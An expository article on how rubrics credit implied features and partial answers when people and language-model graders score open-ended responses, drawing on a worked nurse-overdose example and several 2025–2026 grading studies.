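In *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), an answer that mentioned "irony" had to explain the ironic meaning to get credit for that keyword. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 questions with ideal answers, and 17 language models answered them. Six of the experts scored each response 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it addressed the ideal answer and whether it was accurate and relevant. When a response scored 1, they also scored it on keywords for the skills involved. If the overall score was 0 or 2, every keyword received that score, so the irony rule affected only the breakdown of partly successful answers.

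A response can stay on topic while missing the features. On 40 literary analysis questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the automated graders, gave the models an average of 83.7 per cent for relevance but only 27.6 per cent for covering the ideal answer.

Foster and colleagues compared the experts with Sol and with a much smaller grader, Qwen3 14B. The experts and Sol agreed on which model was better in 132 of 136 pairs. The rank correlation with the experts was 0.99 for Sol and 0.82 for Qwen. However, the experts had scored answers to the original questions, while Sol and Qwen scored new answers to reworded versions. Sol's average score for a model on a question differed from the expert's by at least one point on the two-point scale in 20.7 per cent of cases, and some of that difference may be due to the different answers. The experts could also see the models' names, and the record labels given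 to Sol included them, so shared expectations about the models may have made the rankings more similar. Each response had only one expert score, so the study couldn't measure how closely the experts would have agreed with each other.

The comparison between Sol and Qwen is more direct because both graded the same 36,227 responses. They gave identical scores to 66.5 per cent of the responses. Qwen gave a higher score than Sol to 24.7 per cent and a lower score to 8.8 per cent. They disagreed most often over whether a response deserved partial credit or none.

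Explanations are hard to grade. In one question, a woman asks a man where he got a gardener's phone number, and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean a striking piece of clothing, and he is wearing a bright shirt. One model explained the double meaning with a vinyl record and a track number, neither of which appears in the question. Qwen gave it full marks for explaining a double meaning, while Sol gave it 0. A grader that checks only whether an explanation is present will give credit for made-up ones. A rule that requires explanation therefore needs a grader that can understand the answer, and a weak grader may apply it less reliably than a rule that credits mention. LALA doesn't test this directly, because nobody scored the same responses under both rules.

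### Levels of treatment

Credit can also rise with how well the response treats the feature. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) built a grader called ReVeR that uses two kinds of criterion. On a hard rule, a response scores 1 if it clearly meets the rule and 0 otherwise. On a principle, it scores a whole number from 0 to 100. For principles about coverage, the grader must distinguish superficial mention from partial, adequate, strong and near-ideal treatment.

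The prompt doesn't assign numbers to those five levels, but they match its general descriptions of scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. On that reading, a superficial mention earns about a fifth of the credit, and any score above 80 requires more than "technical presence". A Korean essay rubric in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) uses the same ratio, giving 1 point for evidence without depth and 5 for evidence with it. A grader who credits bare mention would give full marks in both cases.

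Levels give more detail than yes or no, but the grader has to tell them apart. Liu and Wang tested ReVeR on pairs of responses to detailed instructions, where people had already chosen the better response. With the final version of its rubric writer, ReVeR's choice matched theirs on 77.1 per cent of the pairs decided by hard rules but only 46.5 per cent of those decided by principles, which is no better than guessing. The comparison is unfair to principles, because they are used only when both responses meet the same number of hard rules, and such pairs are probably closer in quality. Many principles also concern clarity or usefulness instead of coverage. Still, the result gives little reason to trust a grader's finer distinctions.

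An expert can reward depth without a scale by specifying what the explanation must include. Aich and colleagues' example of a usable decision rule is to count a passage as clear if it defines the term and gives one example. In the nurse case, the expert could keep F4 and add "the staff on duty do not know of the overdose" as a fifth feature. With equal weights, A would then score 80 and C 60. A would lose some credit for leaving out the consequence but keep the credit for everything it stated.

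## Features that can be deduced but are not stated

F1, "the patient received twice the prescribed dose", follows from the three numbers in Response B, but B does not state it. F1 is therefore an implied feature of B, and a grader who credits only what a response states cannot give B credit for it.

Response C says that the staff now on duty do not know of the overdose. That point isn't on the list, but it follows from two listed features, F1 and F4. This is the reverse of B, which states premises from which a listed feature can be deduced. A rubric needs a separate rule for each case, because only B raises the question of whether a response has covered a listed feature.

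### What B scores under each rule

Let S be the number of features that a response states, I the number that it only implies, and λ the credit for an implied feature, from 0 to 1. With equal weights and a list of n features,

coverage = (S + λI) ÷ n.

Response B states F2 and implies F1, so its coverage is (1 + λ) ÷ 4. The table gives its score and band for three values of λ. For comparison, it also includes Response C and a response that copies the whole case. The copy states F2 and F4 and implies F1 and F3.

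| Credit for an implied feature | Response B | Response C | Copy of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 25, band 2 | 50, band 3 | 50, band 3 |
| Half (λ = 0.5) | 37.5, band 2 | 50, band 3 | 75, band 3 |
| Full (λ = 1) | 50, band 3 | 50, band 3 | 100, band 4 |

Half credit raises B's percentage but leaves B in the same band as no credit would. Full credit moves B up a band, level with C.

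Over a whole benchmark, λ, the credit given for implied features, can affect scores more than most other details of the rubric. If responses imply one feature in ten without stating it, the average score is 10 points higher with full credit than with none. By comparison, splitting every bundled criterion in HealthBench Professional changed models' scores by less than 3 points.

### The argument for credit

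The case for giving B full credit has three premises. Stating the three numbers commits B's author to F1. Readers will infer F1 from those numbers. Grading should follow content, not wording, which is why a grader accepts "doubled" for "twice".

The premise about commitment is true but proves little. Anyone who states the axioms of geometry is committed to every theorem, including those that nobody has proved yet. No actual person believes everything that follows from their beliefs, and philosophers call the difficulty this creates for theories of belief the problem of logical omniscience. B's author can't consistently deny that the dose was double but may not have noticed it, and the question was which features matter.

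The premise about readers is stronger, because B sets the dose the patient got against the dose in the chart and joins the two with "where", which suggests a contrast. It is hard to think of a reason for putting these facts together other than to point out a mistake, so a reader would reasonably take B that way. However, an inference from the choice of facts supports only "the dose was wrong". The word "twice" in F1 comes from arithmetic that the writer may or may not have done.

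The premise about content is right for paraphrases but doesn't extend easily to deductions. Someone who understands "doubled" understands "twice" without further thought, but getting from B's numbers to F1 takes a calculation. If the question tests whether respondents can see that the dose was too high, that calculation is part of the content, and B hasn't shown it. If the aim is only to check whether a reader would learn the facts, the missing calculation hardly matters.

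### What goes wrong with full credit

Much can be deduced from any detailed set of facts. With full credit, the copied case scores 100, twice as much as C, whose author had to pick out the overdose and the silence. The copy outscores C for any value of λ above 0. Banning quotation of the case would not prevent this, since a respondent could paraphrase it and imply just as much.

Graders can also supply the step that the question is testing. They have F1 in front of them when they read B, so they look for a way to deduce it from B's numbers and find one. Without the list, some of them might have passed over the numbers. Graders also know details of the case that an answer may leave out. The answer "She gave 80 mg where the chart says 1 mg per kg" doesn't imply F1 on its own, because it omits the patient's weight, but a grader who remembers that the patient weighs 40 kg may not notice the omission.

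Finally, graders differ in what they can infer. A pharmacist may see the overdose in B, while a hurried grader may see only three figures. If deducible features receive full credit, B would score 50 from one and 25 from the other, although both are following the same rule. There is some evidence of this in exam marking. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Emirtekin and Özarslan in which four language models marked university students' short answers. The models agreed with people more closely on criteria about facts and definitions than on criteria that required inference or awareness of context. The comparison is loose, because a criterion that requires inference from the student may not require it from the grader.

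### What a typical reader would infer

Research on language processing has a standard, called textual entailment, for deciding when one text supports another. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set it out for a competition in 2005. A text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This is looser than logical entailment because the hypothesis doesn't have to be certain and the reader may draw on ordinary background knowledge. The 2013 SemEval competition on grading student answers was also the eighth in this series of challenges, so its organisers already saw grading as a related problem.

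By this standard, B probably entails F1, because most adults can multiply 40 by 1 and see that 80 is too much. The standard also excludes far-fetched deductions, since a typical reader of the axioms of geometry doesn't infer the theorems.

The typical-reader standard has two weaknesses as a rule for grading. First, the typical reader varies with the subject. Someone who has never studied chemistry infers nothing from a remark about hydrogen bonds, while a chemist may infer a lot, so the rubric has to specify whose inferences count. Second, the standard was meant for tasks such as answering questions from documents, where the text only has to support the answer, whether or not its author saw the connection. In an exam, whether the student saw the connection may be what matters most.

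Rodney Nielsen, Wayne Ward and James Martin dealt with this in their facet labels for the school science answers used in SemEval. "Expressed" covered facets that the student stated directly or that followed from the answer by simple reasoning. "Inferred" covered facets that took harder reasoning, or a judgment about what the student must have meant. Other labels marked contradictions and facets that the student hadn't addressed.

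Easy deductions count as expressed, so an annotator who found the arithmetic simple would label B's F1 as expressed, like A's "double the dose on the chart". An annotator who relied on the contrast in B's wording would label it as inferred.

The labels also separate how a feature is present in the response from how much credit it earns. A grader who records "stated", "implied" or "absent" for each feature doesn't have to choose a value for λ. The benchmark's developers can then calculate scores under all three rules from one round of grading. For B, they could report a score of 25 and note that it rises to 50 if implied features count.

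### GPT-4's inferences in a biology exam

*SteLLA* (Qiu, White and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on a task where students often implied features without stating them. Students in an introductory biology course looked at pictures of three molecules, ranked them from most hydrophobic (water-repelling) to most hydrophilic (water-attracting) and briefly explained their ranking. The researchers collected 175 explanations, averaging 39 words each.

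According to the reference answer, molecule 1 consists entirely of carbon and hydrogen atoms. That makes it non-polar, meaning that its electric charge is evenly spread, and so very hydrophobic. Molecule 3 has an oxygen atom that can form hydrogen bonds, which makes it polar and hydrophilic. The instructor's rubric gave one mark for each of four points, and the researchers turned these into questions:

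- Does molecule 3 have an oxygen atom or an OH group?
- Can molecule 3 form hydrogen bonds?
- What does molecule 1 consist of?
- Is molecule 1 entirely non-polar?

Two undergraduates who had already taken the course graded every explanation, giving 1 or 0 for each question, with no half credit on the grounds that each question covered a single point. They then discussed their disagreements under the instructor's guidance and agreed on final labels. GPT-4 Turbo did the same task after seeing four graded examples.

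GPT-4 matched 83.6 per cent of the final labels (kappa 0.67), while a human grader matched 91.6 per cent (kappa 0.83). The comparison favours the human because the two human graders had decided the final labels.

The graders also read GPT-4's reasons for 676 of its grades and found only one that was irrelevant to the grade. When GPT-4 was wrong, it had usually found the right facts and inferred too much or too little from them.

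Qiu and colleagues print three explanations with all their verdicts. Converted to a 0–100 scale, the scores are as follows.

| What the student wrote | Final labels | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule 1 is a carbon chain and can't form hydrogen bonds; molecule 3 can, because of its oxygen | 75 | 75 |
| Molecule 1 is all carbons and can't form hydrogen bonds; molecule 2 has an OH and can | 75 | 25 |
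| Molecule 1 has no donor or acceptor; molecule 3 has an oxygen but can't form hydrogen bonds | 25 | 50 |

The student in the last row wrote that molecule 1 "does not have donor or acceptor". Donors and acceptors are the parts of a molecule that form hydrogen bonds. GPT-4 treated the answer as suggesting that the molecule is non-polar and gave the mark. The human graders did not, because the question was meant to test whether students knew the concept of non-polarity. This disagreement changed the score by 25 points, the same as the difference between no credit and full credit for Response B.

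Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's reading might be true in general, but a lack of hydrogen-bond donors and acceptors doesn't strictly imply that a molecule is non-polar. Chloromethane is polar, although by the usual count it has neither. GPT-4 was also inconsistent. It withheld the mark from the other two students because they hadn't directly said that molecule 1 is non-polar, although both had written that it is hydrophobic and can't form hydrogen bonds, which supports non-polarity at least as well.

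The same student's remark about molecule 3 shows why graders can't assume that students understand what their statements imply. The student wrote that its oxygen atom "is an acceptor, but cannot form H-bonds". By definition, an acceptor can take part in a hydrogen bond, so the second half of the sentence contradicts the first. If the student had stopped at "acceptor", a grader who gave full credit for implied features would have awarded the mark for hydrogen bonds, even though the student believed the atom could not form them.

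The human graders did accept some inferences. The reference answer includes both carbon and hydrogen, but the instructor accepted carbon alone, and GPT-4's instructions were to give the mark to any answer that "mentions or implies" it. When a student wrote that molecule 1 "is all carbons and it can't make hydrogen bonds", both GPT-4 and the graders gave the mark. The instructor had approved this inference beforehand, which is the important difference from the remark about donors and acceptors.

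The second row of the table shows a different kind of disagreement. The student discussed the OH group on molecule 2, but the rubric's questions were about molecule 3. GPT-4 gave no marks for either question about molecule 3. The graders gave marks for both, because the student clearly understood that an OH group lets a molecule form hydrogen bonds. They were crediting an understanding that wasn't in the rubric, rather than implied features, since nothing about molecule 3 follows from a statement about molecule 2. The graders and the instructor later agreed that GPT-4 had graded correctly under its instructions. Part of the gap between 0.67 and 0.83 may therefore come from the rubric rather than the model.

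The prompt already told GPT-4 to rely on the question, the full-credit answer and the student's answer, "and nothing else". Qiu and colleagues still found it hard to eliminate the excessive inferences by refining the prompt.

GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so its error rate is a poor estimate for current graders, but it is less clear whether better models would avoid this mistake. A more capable grader knows more chemistry and can deduce more features that a response doesn't state. However, in the LALA benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol graded the same responses more strictly than the much smaller Qwen3 14B. Neither LALA nor the 2026 studies of written rules described below separate implied features from stated ones, and the 2026 studies also change many parts of a prompt at once or use the rule to train a model. A direct test would have current models grade responses like B, change only the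 rule, and compare the grades with people's verdicts on each implied feature.

### Points that follow from the list

Response C contains an inference from F1 and F4 that the staff on duty don't know of the overdose. This is probably true, but they could have found out from the patient's record or condition. The inference would pass the test of textual entailment, since a typical reader who hears that the nurse told nobody would assume that her colleagues don't know.

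The inference can't add to C's score while the list has four features, however natural it is. C already has credit for F1 and F4. If the grader gave a point for the consequence, it would add to the numerator but not the denominator. C would then score 3 ÷ 4, or 75, with only two of the four features, and Response A with the same sentence added would score 5 ÷ 4, or 125. C's other unlisted point, the antidote, doesn't follow from the list and raises separate questions.

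Stating a consequence of a feature also doesn't count as stating the feature. Suppose C had left out "told nobody" and said only that the staff on duty don't know of the overdose. That wouldn't establish F4, because the nurse could have told a doctor who has since gone home. Graders who notice that two statements are connected can easily infer the wrong one from the other.

The expert can solve the problem before grading by listing the consequence as a fifth feature. On that list, A scores 80, C 60 and B 20 for what they state. But if the rubric also gives full credit for implied features, C gets no extra credit for stating the consequence. A's statement that she "still hasn't told anyone" implies that the staff don't know, so A scores 100 without mentioning them. B rises to 40 and C stays at 60. Every response that states both F1 and F4 automatically gets a third point, so the new feature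 only adds weight to the old ones. An expert who lists consequences should therefore not let graders infer them.

### Written rules

Three recent systems include instructions about inference, and each handles it differently.

The strictest instructions are in the study by Baumartz and colleagues, in which 15 open-weight models graded 631 German students' responses to tasks in economics and medicine. For one of several kinds of prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the researchers' own prompts and added rules. Graders may accept synonyms, abbreviations and spelling mistakes, but they must not read beyond the text, add implicit statements or count hints. When in doubt, they must answer no to a yes-or-no criterion and choose the lower level on a scale. Under these rules B would score 25.

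The researchers then checked whether a model could replace one human rater without lowering the raters' agreement with each other. For 91 of 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could. In medicine, the strict prompts were the best choice for 24 criteria, second only to prompts that asked about one criterion at a time. In the main comparison, they weren't the best for any economics criterion.

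This difference makes sense because most of the medical criteria ask whether the response mentions a particular diagnosis, test or treatment, and the human raters often answered no. A grader that answers no when in doubt will therefore often match them. The economics criteria include the coherence of an argument and the number of arguments, which are harder to judge without interpretation. But the strict prompts differed from the others in many ways, and nobody tested the ban on implicit statements separately. The human raters hadn't received that rule and often disagreed with each other, especially in economics, so agreement with them is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

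Choosing the lower level when in doubt may offset some of the errors language models make when scoring, because Cong and colleagues found that models' mistakes on hard answers mostly raised scores. However, this rule also introduces an error by marking down respondents who write concisely.

*REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores inference separately. Its system rates an answer on several named qualities and predicts the grade from those ratings, so a teacher can see where the grade came from. For a set of 31,069 answers to reading-comprehension questions, it uses seven qualities, each rated from 1 to 3. One of these, "inference accuracy", measures how correct the reasoning is when it goes beyond what the passage says. Completeness and support from the passage are rated separately.

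Rating inference as a separate dimension suits C better than B. A grader could rate the inference C drew without changing the coverage score, but the scale (incorrect, partially correct, correct) has no level for B, which left the inference to the reader. A separate dimension also doesn't determine how much inference should count towards the final grade. Zhao and colleagues let the system learn that from graded examples. Their best version matched 77.4 per cent of the ratings on this set, but the figure averages all seven qualities, so the model could be worse at judging inference than at judging, say, clarity.

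*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives less credit for a premise than for a conclusion. It trains a model to research a question on the web and write a report. Each time the model opens a page, a second model judges how much new support the page provides for each criterion of a good report. Strong, direct evidence earns 0.5 and partial evidence earns 0.2. For criteria that require reasoning, the instructions allow a useful premise to receive the lower score. That score is 40 per cent of the higher one, a ratio that would give B 0.4 for F1 and a total of 35.

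That would misuse the rule, though, because Zhu and colleagues don't apply it to finished answers. When the judge marks the report, it gives the top mark only to answers that explicitly address every essential component, and it must not give a high score if one is "only vaguely implied". A premise on a web page is useful because the model can still draw the conclusion later, whereas a finished report either includes the conclusion or doesn't.

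The system also has a rule for checking citations, under which a source supports a claim if it says the same thing in other words, but "a plausible inference" isn't enough. Yet the judge is also told to assess factual entailment, and the instructions don't cover inferences that are certain. If a report cited B's sentence for the claim that the patient received twice the prescribed dose, two careful judges could disagree about whether the citation supports it.

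Training with credit for web pages raised the model's average on four research benchmarks from 58.2 to 61.7. This supports rewarding the search for evidence, but it doesn't show that 0.2 is the right amount of credit. In a separate analysis, the researchers changed the levels of credit in several ways, including halving the lower level and reducing the maximum for each step. The overall training signal for a step kept the same sign at least 96.6 per cent of the time. The exact figure matters little in training because the system compares steps with each other, but any change in λ directly affects a coverage score.

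### One obvious step

A common compromise is to credit an implied feature if it follows in one obvious step, but steps are as hard to count as features. The table shows what a reader has to add to reach F1 from three sentences.

| Sentence | What the reader adds |
|---|---|
| "She gave 80 mg when the chart called for 40 mg." | 80 is twice 40 |
| "A 40 kg patient got 80 mg where the chart says 1 mg per kg." | 40 times 1 is 40; 80 is twice 40 |
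| "She gave 80 mg where the chart says 1 mg per kg." | the patient's weight, then both calculations |

The first sentence passes, and the last fails because it depends on a fact from outside the response. B's version, the middle one, strictly takes two steps, but many readers would do the multiplication without noticing and count one. B would therefore score 25 or 50 depending on how the grader counts, and the rule was supposed to prevent that disagreement.

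The word "obvious" is also a problem. For someone who knows chemistry, "non-polar" is a single short step from "no donor or acceptor", so the limit wouldn't have stopped GPT-4. The limit should at least also exclude steps that use facts from the case that the response omits, or the knowledge that the question is testing.

A more reliable method is for the expert to list the accepted inferences for each feature. For F1, the rubric could accept "80 mg instead of 40 mg" and reject the weight, the amount and the rate without a comparison. The biology instructor did something similar by accepting carbon alone. If graders had followed that instruction and otherwise credited only what students stated, they would have reproduced all six final labels for molecule 1 in the three printed explanations. GPT-4 reproduced five. Three explanations are a very small sample, and the researchers chose them as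 illustrations, but the method at least leaves the decision to the expert, who knows what the question is for.

The expert won't foresee every inference, but can find the common ones by reading a sample of responses before grading begins. For doubtful cases, the expert could show the response to a few people who haven't seen the list and ask them what problem it describes. If nearly all of them mention a double dose, the response has communicated F1. If they mention it only after seeing the list, the graders probably got it from the list too.

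Whether to credit implied features by default depends on what the score is for. In a test of what respondents notice, such as the nurse case, implied features should get no credit unless the expert has approved the inference. In a check of whether a summary passes on the facts, crediting whatever a typical reader would infer is more sensible, because the reader's knowledge matters rather than the writer's. When training a model, giving a smaller reward for stating the premises can encourage progress towards a conclusion the model doesn't yet reach.

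Respondents need to know the rule as well. If the question included "state each feature outright, even if it seems obvious", B could no longer argue that the overdose was too obvious to mention. A respondent who still gave only the three numbers would have a much weaker claim to F1.

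## Partial credit

A response can earn partial credit in two ways. It may identify some features completely and miss the others, as Response C does when it states the overdose and the silence but not the deadline. It may also identify a feature only in part, for example by saying that the dose was wrong but not that it was double. In both cases the score falls between 0 and 100, and a reader can't tell from the score alone why the response lost credit.

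Suppose a Response D to the nurse question reads: "The patient got the wrong dose. Staff are supposed to report errors, she has waited a while, and she hasn't told the doctor." D covers roughly half of each feature. It leaves out that the dose was double (F1), that staff have an hour to report (F2), that the hour is over (F3) and that the nurse has told nobody (F4). With half credit for each, D scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4, or 50. If the grader ignores C's remark about the chart, it also scores 50, with two complete features and two missing ones.

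The two authors need different advice. C's author should have read the ward's reporting rule, while D's author found every topic but was vague about all of them. The tie also depends entirely on the half credit. D would score 0, the same as a blank page, if partly identified features earned nothing, and 100, the same as Response A, if they earned full credit. Depending on the credit given, D could land in band 1, 3 or 4 on the four-band scale.

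A benchmark's developers can show how answers with the same score differ by also publishing how many features each answer covers fully, covers half and misses. Answers C and D both score two out of four, but C covers two features fully and misses the other two, while D half covers all four.

### Half credit or a finer list

Yu and colleagues' scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 is common, but it often raises the question of what 0.5 means. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tell their grading models to give half credit when some elements are present but "incomplete, lacking depth, or missing important aspects". This covers two different shortcomings. D's "wrong dose" lacks part of F1. Response A states F1 in full but says nothing more about it, which a grader might call a lack of depth. Both could get 0.5. Half credit for an implied feature, such as F1 in Response B, would add a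 third meaning.

Graders may also give 0.5 because they can't decide. Such a score reflects their doubt rather than the response. Nagl recommends separate labels for when the response doesn't meet a criterion, the criterion doesn't apply, the grader is unsure, or the check itself failed.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the rubric has to count a partly identified feature as either covered or not covered. Under the true-or-false prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the grader answers false if the response misses any part of a criterion, except in lists that begin with words such as "for example", where one item is enough. D scores 0 under that rule.

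The expert can soften this by splitting each feature in two, such as F1 into "wrong dose" and "twice too high", and giving each part half the feature's weight. D would then get four of the eight points, or 50 again, without any half verdicts. The list of verdicts would also show exactly what D left out. But the expert must decide in advance where to split each feature, and some, such as "the deadline has passed", are hard to split.

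*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) scores language models this way on written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. The model Sabiá-4 splits each official answer into equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the proportion that a response meets determines its score out of 10. One question asks about the role of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, in muscle contraction. The official answer is that ATP supplies the energy for detaching the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. Sabiá-4 splits this into three criteria: ATP supplies energy, the cross-bridges detach, and the proteins are actin and myosin. A response that omits the detachment meets two of the three and scores 6.67.

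That score is generous, because the energy is used for the detachment, and equal weighting makes the detachment worth no more than the names of the proteins. If the official answer had contained only one feature, the same response would have scored 0 on a yes-or-no scale and probably 5 if half credit were allowed.

The yes-or-no criteria were fairly easy to apply. Two people gave the same verdict on 94.5 per cent of 200 items. Sabiá-4 agreed with one of them on 89.5 per cent and with the other on 87.0 per cent, and its most common error was giving credit that people withheld. But Santos and colleagues didn't try a half-credit scale on the same responses, so the figures don't show which scoring method is better.

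### When one feature is required

Additive scoring lets any feature make up for a missing one of the same weight. This suits the nurse question as asked, because noticing the overdose is worth something whether or not the respondent also notices the deadline, and the score should rise with each feature covered.

Now suppose the nurse has to write a note for the doctor taking over the patient's care, and the expert grades it against the same four features. A note with F2, F3 and F4 but not F1 scores 75. The doctor would learn that the nurse had failed to report an error on time, but not that the patient had received a double dose. The rubric should require F1 here, for example by failing any note that omits it or capping that note's score at 25. A pass mark of 75 would not help, because the note reaches it.

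Requiring a feature makes the grader's verdict on it much more important. If a grader overlooks F1 in a complete note, the writer loses 25 points under additive scoring, but 75 if notes without F1 are capped at 25. The rubric's author also has to decide whether half of F1 is enough. "Wrong dose" isn't enough for the doctor, because it could mean that the patient received too little.

Real grading systems often call some features essential but let an answer make up for missing them with other features. Sharma and colleagues label the criteria with the highest weights, 4 and 5, as mandatory and describe a response that lacks one as fundamentally flawed. But their formula is additive, so a response that misses a mandatory criterion worth 5 can recover the points from two optional ones worth 3 and 2. They acknowledge that a score of 60 per cent could mean either dangerous gaps or a sound answer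 that lacks polish, so they report failures on mandatory and optional criteria separately.

The Thai bar exam's scoring rule is not additive. As *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* explains, the exam's regulation sets eight tiers based on whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct answer with unusable reasoning gets 0 or 1, while an incorrect answer with good reasoning gets 2 to 4, so being right can't make up for unusable reasoning. The score alone doesn't always identify the tier, because a wrong answer with somewhat acceptable reasoning can also get a 1. The study's grading models had to return both the tier and the score, which removes this ambiguity.

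A requirement can also apply to each feature separately. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a sentence in a report earned credit for a nugget only if the sources it cited supported it.

Without rules about fatal errors, a response that should fail can get a high score. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a language model graded three model-written judgments from the exam for the public procurement appeals board. The grader had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nobody tested whether a written rule about fatal errors would have closed the gap. Examiners also disagree about which errors are fatal, so the expert would have to list them before grading.

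When one feature depends on another, additive scoring can instead be too harsh. A respondent might write, "Staff have four hours to report errors, so she still has an hour left." The first half gets F2 wrong. The second half denies F3 but follows correctly from the first, so the respondent loses 50 points for one misreading. German examination law forbids examiners to count an error twice like this. According to Nagl, they should judge the later step against the candidate's own earlier decision, though they may decide how much weight the later step still carries. Half credit for F3 would be a reasonable way to apply this principle, since full credit would reward the respondent for contradicting the benchmark answer.

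### Partial support at TREC

TREC's original nuggets allowed only a yes-or-no judgment, according to *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024). In the 2024 evaluation, which tested systems that search documents and write an answer from them, assessors and GPT-4o marked each nugget as "support", "partial support" or "not support".

Pradeep and colleagues give an example about African rulers' role in the slave trade. One nugget was that the rulers exchanged slaves for firearms. The answer mentioned "economic benefits they received in exchange", and GPT-4o marked the nugget as partly supported.

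The main score counted only "vital" nuggets, those that a good answer must contain, and gave no credit for the middle label, partial support. The score was additive, so missing a vital nugget lowered an answer's average but did not fail the answer. A year later, the organisers still reported a strict score for vital nuggets (*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, 2026).

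GPT-4o used the middle label, partial support, far more often than human assessors did. On 36 topics where both judged the same nuggets, the model chose it in 18.7 per cent of cases and the assessors in 6.6 per cent. On 20 other topics, the figures were 17.6 and 3.5 per cent. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the model was somewhat stricter than the assessors, but judging by the published shares for the 36 topics, this seems to depend on how much credit partial support receives.

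| Credit for partial support | Credited by people (%) | Credited by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.2 |
| Half | 38.9 | 36.6 |
| Full | 42.2 | 45.9 |

When partial support earns no credit, GPT-4o looks much stricter than people. With half credit the difference nearly disappears, and with full credit GPT-4o is more generous. The other 20 topics show the same pattern. GPT-4o gave the partial-support label, which earns nothing under a strict score, to many nuggets that people would have credited. Strict scoring therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of that label if graders can still use it.

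Pradeep and colleagues warn that another prompt or model might behave differently, and GPT-4o is now old. They also had only one set of human labels, so they couldn't tell how much two assessors would differ over partial support.

### Two levels against three

*ResearchRubrics* has the most direct comparison of yes-or-no verdicts with half credit. It tests "deep research" agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports. It has 101 tasks, each with 20 to 43 criteria, for a total of 2,593. People wrote and reviewed all the criteria without help from a language model. Weights run from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. A report's score is its total weighted credit divided by the sum of the positive weights.

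Nine experts graded 303 reports, one from each of three agents for every task. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them too, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Sharma and colleagues measured each model's agreement with the experts by macro F1. Each label's F1 score combines how often the experts gave the label when the model did with how often the model gave it when the experts did. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the labels, and 1 means perfect agreement.

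Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two scoring levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

The first half of that conclusion deserves less weight, because nobody graded the reports again on a two-level scale. Sharma and colleagues made the two-level labels by changing every "partially satisfied" to "not satisfied". Merging labels can never reduce the number of matching verdicts, and it added a match wherever an expert had chosen one of these two labels and the model the other.

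Random guessing also gets a lower macro F1 when there are more labels. A grader who guessed at random, but used each label as often as the experts did, would score about 0.50 on two levels and 0.33 on three. The average results, 0.73 and 0.55, are 46 and 32 per cent of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. The three-level verdicts are therefore still worse, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores. The middle label probably accounts for much of the gap. It counts for a third of the three-level measure although, judging by the agents' scores, partly satisfied criteria carried only about 12 to 16 per cent of the weight.

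These figures compare models with people, so they can't show whether the experts would also have agreed less with each other when using three levels. Lower agreement among the experts would be the best evidence that the middle label is itself ambiguous.

Readers can judge the claim about discrimination by comparing the agents' scores. Sharma and colleagues report these scores with no credit and with half credit for partly satisfied criteria, and the scores with full credit can be calculated from those.

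| Agent | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 61.5 | 67.7 | 73.9 |
| OpenAI | 59.7 | 66.4 | 73.1 |
| Perplexity | 48.7 | 56.6 | 64.5 |

The agents rank in the same order in every column, with or without half credit. This is weak evidence that half credit doesn't affect rankings, because there were only three agents, one of them far behind, and averages over 101 tasks smooth out differences between single reports. Gemini's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 1.8 points to 1.3 with half credit because OpenAI's agent partly satisfied more criteria. The smaller lead might mean that half credit is worse at distinguishing agents, or it might more accurately reflect how similar these two are. A better test would use many reports that experts had already ranked by quality, and count how often each scale reproduced their order.

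Responses C and D show what such a test might find. Without half credit, D gets the same score as a blank answer, which is wrong if the aim is to measure how much a respondent noticed. Half credit is most useful for grading individual answers, particularly weak ones, and least useful for ranking systems over a large benchmark.

As with implied features, a third label lets developers decide after grading what it is worth. They can't recover it from yes-or-no verdicts.

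The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, including short examples in the criteria raised macro F1 by 1 to 4 points on both scales. Having a language model rewrite the criteria at greater length lowered macro F1 by 15 to 22 points. An expert who wants consistent half credit should therefore give an example of a half-credit answer for each feature, such as "wrong dose" for feature F1, and keep the rest of the criteria short.

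### Five labels and ten-point verdicts

Finer labels also lowered agreement in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026). Qwen 2.5 72B graded short school science answers from the SemEval data with two, three and five labels. Accuracy fell from 76 per cent with two labels to 57 per cent with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

Partial credit explains only part of this. As Deng and colleagues point out, the five labels are categories, not steps on a scale. Confusing "contradictory" with "irrelevant" counts as an error in their study, but the answer would earn nothing either way. Other errors do affect partial credit. The model's most common mistake was to confuse correct and partially correct answers, in both directions. It also often called irrelevant answers partially correct, which in the nurse case would mean half credit for "the dose matters here".

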